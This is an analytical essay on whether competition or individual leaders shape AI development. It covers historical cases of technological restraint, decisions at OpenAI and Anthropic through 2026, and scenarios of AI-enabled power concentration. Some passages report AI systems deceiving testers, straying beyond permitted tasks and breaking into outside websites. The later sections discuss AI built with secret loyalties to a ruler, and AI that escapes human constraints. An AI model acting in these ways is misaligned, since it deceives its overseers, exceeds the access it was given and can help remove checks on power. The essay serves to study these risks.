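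### How competition selects technologies

Some historians of technology insist that a new technology only opens a door and people choose whether to walk through. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He had developed the idea in a 2015 academic article. Any group can ignore a new technology at first. If one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. The groups that survive will tend to be those that use the technology, whatever most people wanted.

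A small calculation shows how slowly this can work. Suppose that ten countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that lets it grow by 5% a year while the others grow by 3%. After ten years the adopter is only 21% larger than each of its rivals, which could still refuse the technology without much harm. After 120 years it is ten times as large as each of them and has more than half of the total:

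(1.05 / 1.03)¹²⁰ ≈ 10, and 10 / (10 + 9) = 53%

Rulers who dislike the technology can therefore keep it out for many years, but most of the world's economy will eventually use it. If the advantage is military, a rival state may have far less time before it has to adopt the technology.

The most important limit on Dafoe's argument is the scale of analysis. Historians who study particular decisions find people with competing ideas and outcomes that could have been different, while those who compare centuries find steady trends that nobody planned. He thinks both can be right. Competition also has to be strong for his argument to hold. According to Poliscidata's summary of research, countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and changes in the concentration of power come before changes in the speed of adoption. Competitive pressure should also be weaker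 if a technology gives its users little advantage or if countries can check that their rivals are keeping an agreement.

AI could meet all the conditions for strong pressure. *Elites and AI* quotes the economist James Miller, who imagined the United States and China each choosing whether to develop superhuman AI slowly and safely or quickly and dangerously. If China goes slowly, the United States can win by going fast, and if China goes fast, the United States won't want to be left behind. China faces the same choice, so both go fast even though both would prefer that neither did. Robin Hanson, another economist, thought Miller's assumptions were extreme. The result does depend on them, because a country would have no reason to race if it believed that fast development would destroy it no matter who won.

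Dafoe thinks individuals matter despite competition. He told 80,000 Hours that a lot depends on the ideas and character of key people at pivotal moments, and that he joined DeepMind partly to advise Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg. He has an obvious reason to believe that joining was worthwhile, but individuals and competition can both matter if competition ensures that somebody will build a technology but leaves some of the terms open.

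### Cases of restraint

Governments have sometimes given up useful or dangerous technologies. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries. *Elites and AI* quotes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, calling this a "shining example". Joy attributed the decision to a realisation that hostile states or terrorists could easily copy weapons that had taken enormous effort to create. The case is consistent with Dafoe's account, because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, so American restraint did not end the competition.

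Protecting the ozone layer was a more complete success. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on a treaty to cut production of the chemicals. Every country eventually joined. But manufacturers were developing substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigeration.

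The limited spread of nuclear weapons is harder to explain by a lack of advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, yet sixty years later there were only nine. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not, partly because the United States protected its allies and put pressure on them, and partly because a treaty gave inspectors access to their nuclear plants. States still competed, but a few strong ones changed what the others stood to gain from building a bomb.

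These cases suggest that restraint is possible when a technology has a substitute or offers little advantage, or when somebody can detect and punish cheating. None of the three required the most powerful countries to give up the technology they most wanted.

### How the choice of cases changes the prediction

A prediction from history depends on the reference class. In MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser and the researcher Jonah Sinick listed six features that a good comparison would share with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities:

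- The threat may appear at an unpredictable time.
- The world has little experience with it.
- A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster and success would have global benefits.

They found no case that had all six. Climate change mostly threatens poor countries, so policymakers have less personal reason to prevent it. Smallpox had killed people for millennia before governments eradicated it. Solar storms might cost up to 30 billion dollars a year, or 1.5 trillion over 50 years, far less than the roughly 13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone.

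Sinick thought the financial crisis was a small but significant reason to doubt that policymakers would manage AI well. The crisis hurt many powerful people, and they still failed to prevent it. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, and officials had dismissed a warning from Brooksley Born, a regulator who was worried about excessive borrowing. Born was right about the danger but had no authority over the officials who disagreed.

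The prediction can change greatly depending on which cases are chosen. The table below gives a rough verdict on six cases. Smallpox, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA count as successes, while climate change, the financial crisis and the 1946 attempt at nuclear control count as failures.

| Cases chosen | Successes | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Health and environment (smallpox, ozone, climate) | 2 of 3 | 67% |
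| Harm from profitable industries (ozone, climate, finance) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Military rivalry between great powers (nuclear control) | 0 of 1 | 0% |

All four selections are defensible for AI, which is profitable and which rival powers also want for their armed forces. The samples are also tiny. With two successes in three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from 9% to 99%.

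Some verdicts are also doubtful. Sinick looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and concluded that leaders had made many poor decisions before and during it. No war followed, so whether the crisis counts as a success or a failure depends on whether an analyst judges the outcome or the decisions. MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions from its cases.

History is therefore more useful as a guide to what usually goes wrong than as a way to estimate a probability. In each failure, people with the power to act expected that acting would bring them losses that others would avoid. Researchers can check whether this is also true of AI without first deciding that AI resembles a bomb or a bank.

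### The 2013 argument and the record to December 2026

Muehlhauser wrote down the argument for hope before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, and he named no company head in it. Its first step has still proved correct. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models.

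Leaders in the United States and China have since had more specific warnings. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to control in internal tests. In China, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

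The second step, from signals to safety measures, has partly held. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar law, effective 1 January 2027, that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation. Illinois adopted its own law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

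Three states with different governors passed similar laws, which suggests that none of the governors was essential. But the decisions were not independent, since New York and Illinois could borrow from California's text. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too, the other two states might have acted later or differently.

Congress took control of atomic research within a year of Hiroshima, but it has passed no binding safety law for frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, examined three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, in mid-2028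 at the earliest.

Talks between the United States and China have produced less than the state laws have. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The plans that Washington and Moscow rejected in 1946 were more detailed than these announcements. The incident channel is closer to the hotline that the two governments set up in 1963, which helped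 them communicate in a crisis but did not limit their weapons.

The third step, from safety measures to adequate handling, remains undecided. Most of the American rules concern disclosure, and a company can disclose a danger without reducing it. METR, the evaluation group that studied research at Anthropic, agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models had been low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards. If so, the absence of a disaster so far is little evidence of whether the measures would work on more capable models.

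An AI disaster would not necessarily lead to better measures. One contributor to a discussion of *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* suggests that an extreme misuse of AI could give power to people who were mainly worried about something else, who might then choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. The American government's response to the attacks of September 2001 included invading Iraq, which was not responsible for them.

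In the invented example at the start, signals and safety measures each had a probability of 0.9. Setting both to 1 raises the chance of adequate handling only from 0.41 to 0.5, because most of the uncertainty is in the third step.

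## Case studies: who decided at AI companies and in governments

Historical comparison can suggest what governments and companies usually do, but not whether a particular person changed a particular decision. Political scientists investigate that through process tracing, which uses dates, emails, minutes and testimony to reconstruct how a decision came about. For each decision, an analyst establishes who chose, who could have blocked the choice, which alternatives people were seriously considering, and what a likely replacement would have done. The last can't be observed, but the other answers narrow the possibilities. If every realistic candidate faced the same opponents and had only one workable option, they would probably all have taken it.

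The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used the term "hoop test" for a condition that an explanation has to meet. For instance, if someone claims that a chief executive stopped a product launch, the executive must have known about the launch beforehand. The claim is wrong if the executive didn't know, but knowing is only weak evidence for it. An email in which the executive orders reluctant engineers to stop would be a "smoking gun", which nearly confirms the claim, though many correct explanations lack such evidence.

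### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

A few people founded OpenAI in December 2015, among them Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk worried that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control advanced AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he worked hard to recruit Sutskever from Google. Nobody had the authority to stop the founders, and Google could only offer its researchers more money to stay. For most of those researchers, the main alternative to OpenAI was similar work at a large company or a university.

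Without OpenAI, other companies would very probably still have built large language models, since Google researchers invented the transformer. But OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit, unlike a typical start-up. That structure remained after Musk left the board in 2018, and it later gave four directors the power to dismiss Altman. The founders also promised to share their research, but by 2023 OpenAI was disclosing almost nothing about how it had trained GPT-4. In 2019 it had set up a profit-making subsidiary because donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, a problem any other head of the organisation would have faced.

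Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, Dario Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI wasn't focusing enough on safety. OpenAI could not use noncompete agreements to stop them, since California law voids most such agreements. Brookings' *Researchers United?* describes an early example of such a departure, the "Traitorous Eight" who left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. From this history, an analyst could have predicted that someone would leave OpenAI to start a competitor, but not that the competitor's purpose would be safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about the dangers of AI, led the first investment of $124 million, so the founders did not have to win over ordinary investors first.

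In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months, and according to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A similar policy may have emerged without Anthropic's founders, because the evaluation group now called METR was promoting such policies at the time. The laws also bind companies whose leaders had no part in the original policy, and Anthropic can't repeal them by changing its own policy.

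### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. A majority was four, so any one of the other four directors, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, could have prevented the dismissal by not supporting it.

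Altman's dismissal depended heavily on who happened to hold a board seat that week. It needed the votes of all four directors who supported it. If each had independently had a 70% chance of supporting it, the chance that all four would was 0.7⁴, or 24%. If an ally of Altman had held any one of their seats, the chance would have been close to zero. Three other directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, and four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine.

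OpenAI's investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit subsidiary, but *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that the board informed Microsoft only after telling Altman, and did not notify other investors. OpenAI's managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement.

Within days, staff, Microsoft and the other investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. By the end of Friday, Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other employees had resigned. On Saturday, Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company, and Fortune (2023) relayed a report that investors wanted to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. The board's interim chief executive, Mira Murati, moved to rehire Altman, so on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

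On Monday Microsoft moved to hire Altman and Brockman and, according to NZ Herald, promised to take any employees who wanted to follow them. That day OpenAI employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. *Staff Protest Leads to Sam Altman Return as OpenAI CEO* (IBTimes UK) puts the number of signatories at more than 730, around 95% of the workforce. Fortune (2023) dates the agreement for Altman's return to Tuesday 21 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

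The directors had the legal authority to keep Altman out, but OpenAI would have lost almost all its staff. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. The realistic alternative to Altman's return was therefore OpenAI's team inside Microsoft, not a more cautious OpenAI. Shear had said publicly that he favoured slowing AI development drastically, but almost all the staff whose work he could have slowed would have left.

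A chief executive without loyal staff and a rich partner would probably have stayed dismissed. Altman's power that weekend was personal, because he no longer held the office. But employees also had money at stake, since many expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars, and it is hard not to sign a letter that nearly all one's colleagues have signed. We therefore can't tell from the number of signatures how many employees would have left for Altman's sake alone.

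### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the old commitment to pause. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to a Time report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The company instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only under certain conditions. Every earlier version had also allowed Anthropic to revise the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July.

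Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". A week before the change, Amodei had said in a podcast interview that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Anthropic's main argument, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), was that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

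A partial slowdown by every developer can reduce the chance that a dangerous model is trained much more than a complete stop by one. Suppose five developers each have a 50% chance of training a certain dangerous model within a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If one developer stops completely, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. If all five slow down enough to halve their individual chances, it falls to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

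But this assumes the other four would carry on as before. A leading company that stopped and explained why might have persuaded a rival to follow, or frightened legislators into acting. Anthropic would have lost sales by pausing, so it had an interest in concluding that a pause was useless.

Another head of Anthropic would probably have dropped the commitment too. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Amodei had left OpenAI partly over safety and had more reason than most to keep the promise. If even he gave it up, competition must severely restrict what a company head can do, at least when keeping a promise means falling behind.

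Antitrust law is an obstacle for company heads who want to slow AI development together. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

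The suit may fail, but lawyers would now advise the heads of these companies to be careful about discussing a pause with a competitor. But the companies have continued to cooperate on standards. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met since July to plan a self-regulatory body, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

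### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic announced its new policy, Amodei met the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss two other restrictions. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for all lawful uses, and this time the company did not give way. Much of the correspondence became public through a lawsuit, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains a detailed chronology.

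Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

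Trump and Hegseth evidently made the government's decision, and officials supplied the reasons afterwards. The law required Hegseth to consult officials and find in writing that no milder measure would work before he excluded a supplier. But the four-page memorandum containing the government's whole justification is dated 2 March, three days after the announcements.

Judges could block the government's measures against Anthropic, but they disagreed about whether to do so. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She struck down the supply chain risk label that Hegseth had applied to the company under one law, and blocked the bans on agencies and contractors. Hegseth had also applied the label under a second law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one on 25 September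 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

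The two courts applied different laws, but they also read the government's motives differently, and reasonable judges could do so even with the same evidence. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". If an official who feared sabotage would send such an email with probability 0.2, and one who was using the label as pressure would send it with probability 0.8, the email multiplies the odds in favour of pressure by four. A judge who began with even odds would then put the probability of pressure at 80%, while one who gave the government the benefit of the doubt, and began with odds of four to one in its favour, would put it at 50%.

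Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon without relying on the sabotage argument. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

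A different head of Anthropic might well have signed. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. But the refusal probably affected the military less than it affected Anthropic. If there was a 90% chance that another company would supply an equivalent model for the same uses, Amodei's refusal lowered the military's chance of getting one by at most 10 percentage points. OpenAI may not have given the Pentagon everything that Anthropic had refused, since its deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

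Who the officials were mattered more to the punishment than to the loss of the contract. The same department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, with both restrictions in force. An ordinary defense secretary who changed his mind about those restrictions would probably have just switched suppliers. Reuters calls the label unprecedented, so an analyst would not have predicted it from the Pentagon's past treatment of American suppliers.

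The government's needs also limited what Trump and Hegseth could do. In April, while the label under the second law was still in force, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic said the dispute had cost it billions of dollars in business, but its record share sale in November still went ahead.

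### The White House commitments

Four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei signed a joint document with Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The companies each promised to introduce internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. The document is officially called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

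Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. Görgen points out that no public authority will receive the audits. Any of the companies could have refused to sign, though refusing might have been unwise for one that still had a court case against the government. The main alternative was legislation. The day before the signing, Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, but the next morning Trump said he would never stifle the technology.

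President Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, which also included outside testing. Two presidents who agreed on very little got similar promises, which suggests that almost any president could. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised in 2026. To that extent, Trump resembles the man in Dahl's example who orders drivers to keep to the right, which they would do anyway.

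Mandatory rules depended more on who was president. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Congress could have prevented this by putting the requirement into law, as California and New York later did with their own rules.

### Safety tests and dismissals at OpenAI

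On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House signing, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

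Jain's team could report a failure, but Altman and the board could presumably have changed the standard or ignored it. They could also have limited access to selected users, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April. Altman publicly supported the decision, telling CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

Earlier in the year, warnings from employees had much less effect. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff told managers the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By late September, the public also knew that the company's agents had got into an Australian government health portal and American government websites.

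Altman ran OpenAI throughout, so his character can't explain why the company kept to its schedule in one case and gave it up in the other. The publicity about the break-ins is a better explanation, though the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been worse than anything OpenAI had seen before. Lawsuits and government attention were growing, and most of Altman's possible replacements would probably have shelved the model too. The choice of leader may have mattered more before the break-ins, when a more cautious one might have acted on the first warnings.

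On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

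Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Whoever is right, the managers could remove three researchers, who had no power to remove them.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report does not show that employees could act on their fears.

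### Whether technical staff hold more power than their chief executives

In an article published by Brookings, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues from supply and demand that the technologists who can advance AI models have power over its direction. An AI technologist once told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model. The number has grown since, but few people can extend what models are able to do, and training more of them takes years. Losing them could destroy a company, so its head has to listen to them. The writer's main example is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023.

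That example is weaker evidence of staff power than it seems, because Microsoft and the other investors wanted the same result as the staff. Microsoft's job offer also meant that staff risked little by threatening to leave. The episode shows that staff backed by money and computing power can defeat a board. Only cases where staff opposed the people who paid for their work can show what staff can do alone.

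In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The employees changed what Google did for several years but had little effect on what the military could buy.

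Staff have been less successful in 2026. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its appeals court case, which Anthropic lost, although judges are not supposed to base rulings on what engineers want, even when engineers are scarce. OpenAI's managers reportedly put the release schedule ahead of warnings about monitoring. Three safety researchers lost their jobs, and there was no sign of a mass resignation like the one that had threatened OpenAI's board.

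The difference between three people and 730 is largely a matter of coordination. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that the outcome can depend on how readily one person joins. Suppose that, among 100 employees, the first will sign a protest alone, the second will sign once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 will end up signing, because each signature prompts the next. If the second employee needed two other signatures instead of one, only the first would sign.

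Two almost identical workforces can therefore behave very differently, and the outcome can depend on whether one person is willing to act early. Employers and competitors can also change how many colleagues must act before each employee will join them. Microsoft's offer made people more willing to sign in 2023. Firing well-known researchers, for whatever reason, probably makes the remaining employees less willing to act.

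The Brookings article concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others will replace those who resign, "often with similar ideas". It proposes that staff organise, for example by electing a representative to the board. If they did, they might become as powerful as the article suggests. For now, chief executives can use their authority at any time, whereas staff have to persuade most of their colleagues to take a risk together. The article is more convincing about small technical choices, such as how to test a model, which researchers make constantly and executives rarely see.

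### Why these cases may mislead

Writers choose famous cases partly because a visible person seemed to matter in them. They rarely write about several companies raising the same price or delaying the same feature for the same reason. Suppose that individuals made a difference in 10 of 100 important decisions about AI. If reporters write about 8 of those 10 and only 9 of the other 90, readers will know of 17 cases. Individuals will have mattered in 8 of those 17, or 47%, compared with 10% of all the decisions.

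Most accounts also come from people with something to gain or defend. In 2023 OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman over safety practices. Fortune cited a Bloomberg report that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to commercialise potentially dangerous AI and how to protect the public. After the dismissal failed, Sutskever said he regretted his part in it, but by then he had good reason to say so. Readers can establish from public records how the four directors voted, but they can't be confident about the directors' reasons.

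The Pentagon dispute is better documented because each side could challenge the other's evidence in court. But the lawyers collected the evidence they needed for their legal arguments, so they had no reason to find out whether another defense secretary would have done the same, and a judge did not have to decide that question.

An analyst could reduce selection bias by starting from a list of decisions instead of well-known stories. For example, the analyst could list every model that five companies released in a year and study a random sample closely. Many of those cases would involve no dispute or memorable executive. Including them would give a better idea of how often it matters who is in charge, provided the companies let researchers read internal emails.

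## Forecasts and simulations: whether control could narrow to a few people

Every leader in the historical evidence needed other people. OpenAI's board took Altman back in 2023 because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and it could not run the company without them. If AI systems could do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, past behaviour might be a poor guide to what leaders could do. Nobody has observed this, so the evidence consists of arguments, personal estimates and games.

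Economic power is still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Measured by income, the effective number of countries is therefore at least four. If one country's share rose to 70%, the effective number would be about two at most. But a country's income doesn't show how many of its people have any influence over its government, and AI might change that number before it changes countries' shares of income.

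### Leaders who need fewer followers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and tried to take over the government. Members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

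Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check in several ways. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obeyed only one person. Someone inside an AI company could build systems that appeared to follow the law but secretly served their builder. A few officials could keep for themselves an AI much better than any human at strategy or persuasion. Once in power, such a group would have little to fear from strikes and could replace the supporters who had helped it.

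Suppose a president who wants to cancel an election needs ten commanders to obey, and each would obey with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If AI systems that always obey take over seven of the posts, the president needs only three people to obey, and the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 0.51.

The president's character then matters more too. Suppose this president would try to cancel the election with probability 0.5, and the likely replacement with probability 0.1. Multiplying the two parts of Greenstein's test gives the president's influence on the outcome:

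- with ten human commanders, (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.11 = 0.04
- with three human commanders, (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.51 = 0.20

Studying individuals would therefore become more useful for predicting politics, which fits Jones and Olken's finding that rulers affected economic growth more when they faced fewer constraints.

The example assumes that the AI systems always obey. Human commanders decide individually, whereas seven copies of one model would probably all respond the same way. If developers had successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, all seven would refuse and the attempt would fail. The outcome would depend heavily on who chose the training and whether anyone else could check it. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

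AI systems that do employees' work could also change who wins a dispute inside a company. If AI systems could have done the staff's work, OpenAI's directors might have kept Altman out in 2023. A chief executive with the same systems could more easily ignore staff who objected to a release. In both cases, whoever has the right to direct the systems gains the advantage, and that may not be the best-known person in the company. This is still mostly a prediction, since Anthropic estimated that Claude led only a minority of its research.

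Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, told 80,000 Hours that rich people can't easily turn money into work today because workers have particular skills, refuse some tasks and become hard to coordinate in large numbers. An owner of AI systems could avoid most of these limits by paying for more chips and running more copies. Hadshar imagines a country that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by large technology companies help political parties choose candidates. Voters there no longer have jobs, so they support whoever offers them the most money from the state.

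Her interviewer asked why checks and balances would not prevent this. Hadshar replied that people might not understand in time what was happening, either because events moved too fast or because powerful people deliberately confused them. She also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration if AI never advanced beyond its current abilities. Her argument depends on AI eventually replacing most or all human work, and no earlier technology has done that.

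### When a short lead becomes a large one

The leading AI companies are now only months apart. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that this small gap may not protect anyone if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Each month would then bring more progress than the last, so a lag of a few months would mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

The table below shows how this could happen. Two companies follow the same path three months apart, and the pace of progress doubles every three months.

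| Time | Leader's pace (units a month) | Leader's total | Follower's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 months | 4 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| 12 months | 8 | 45 | 21 | 24 |

After a year, the follower is still three months behind, but the gap is 24 units, or two years of progress at the original pace.

In Cotra's scenario, no other AI could defend against the leading company's AI, so the police and the armed forces would have to rely on that company. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, he could have more power over the government than it had over him. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons.

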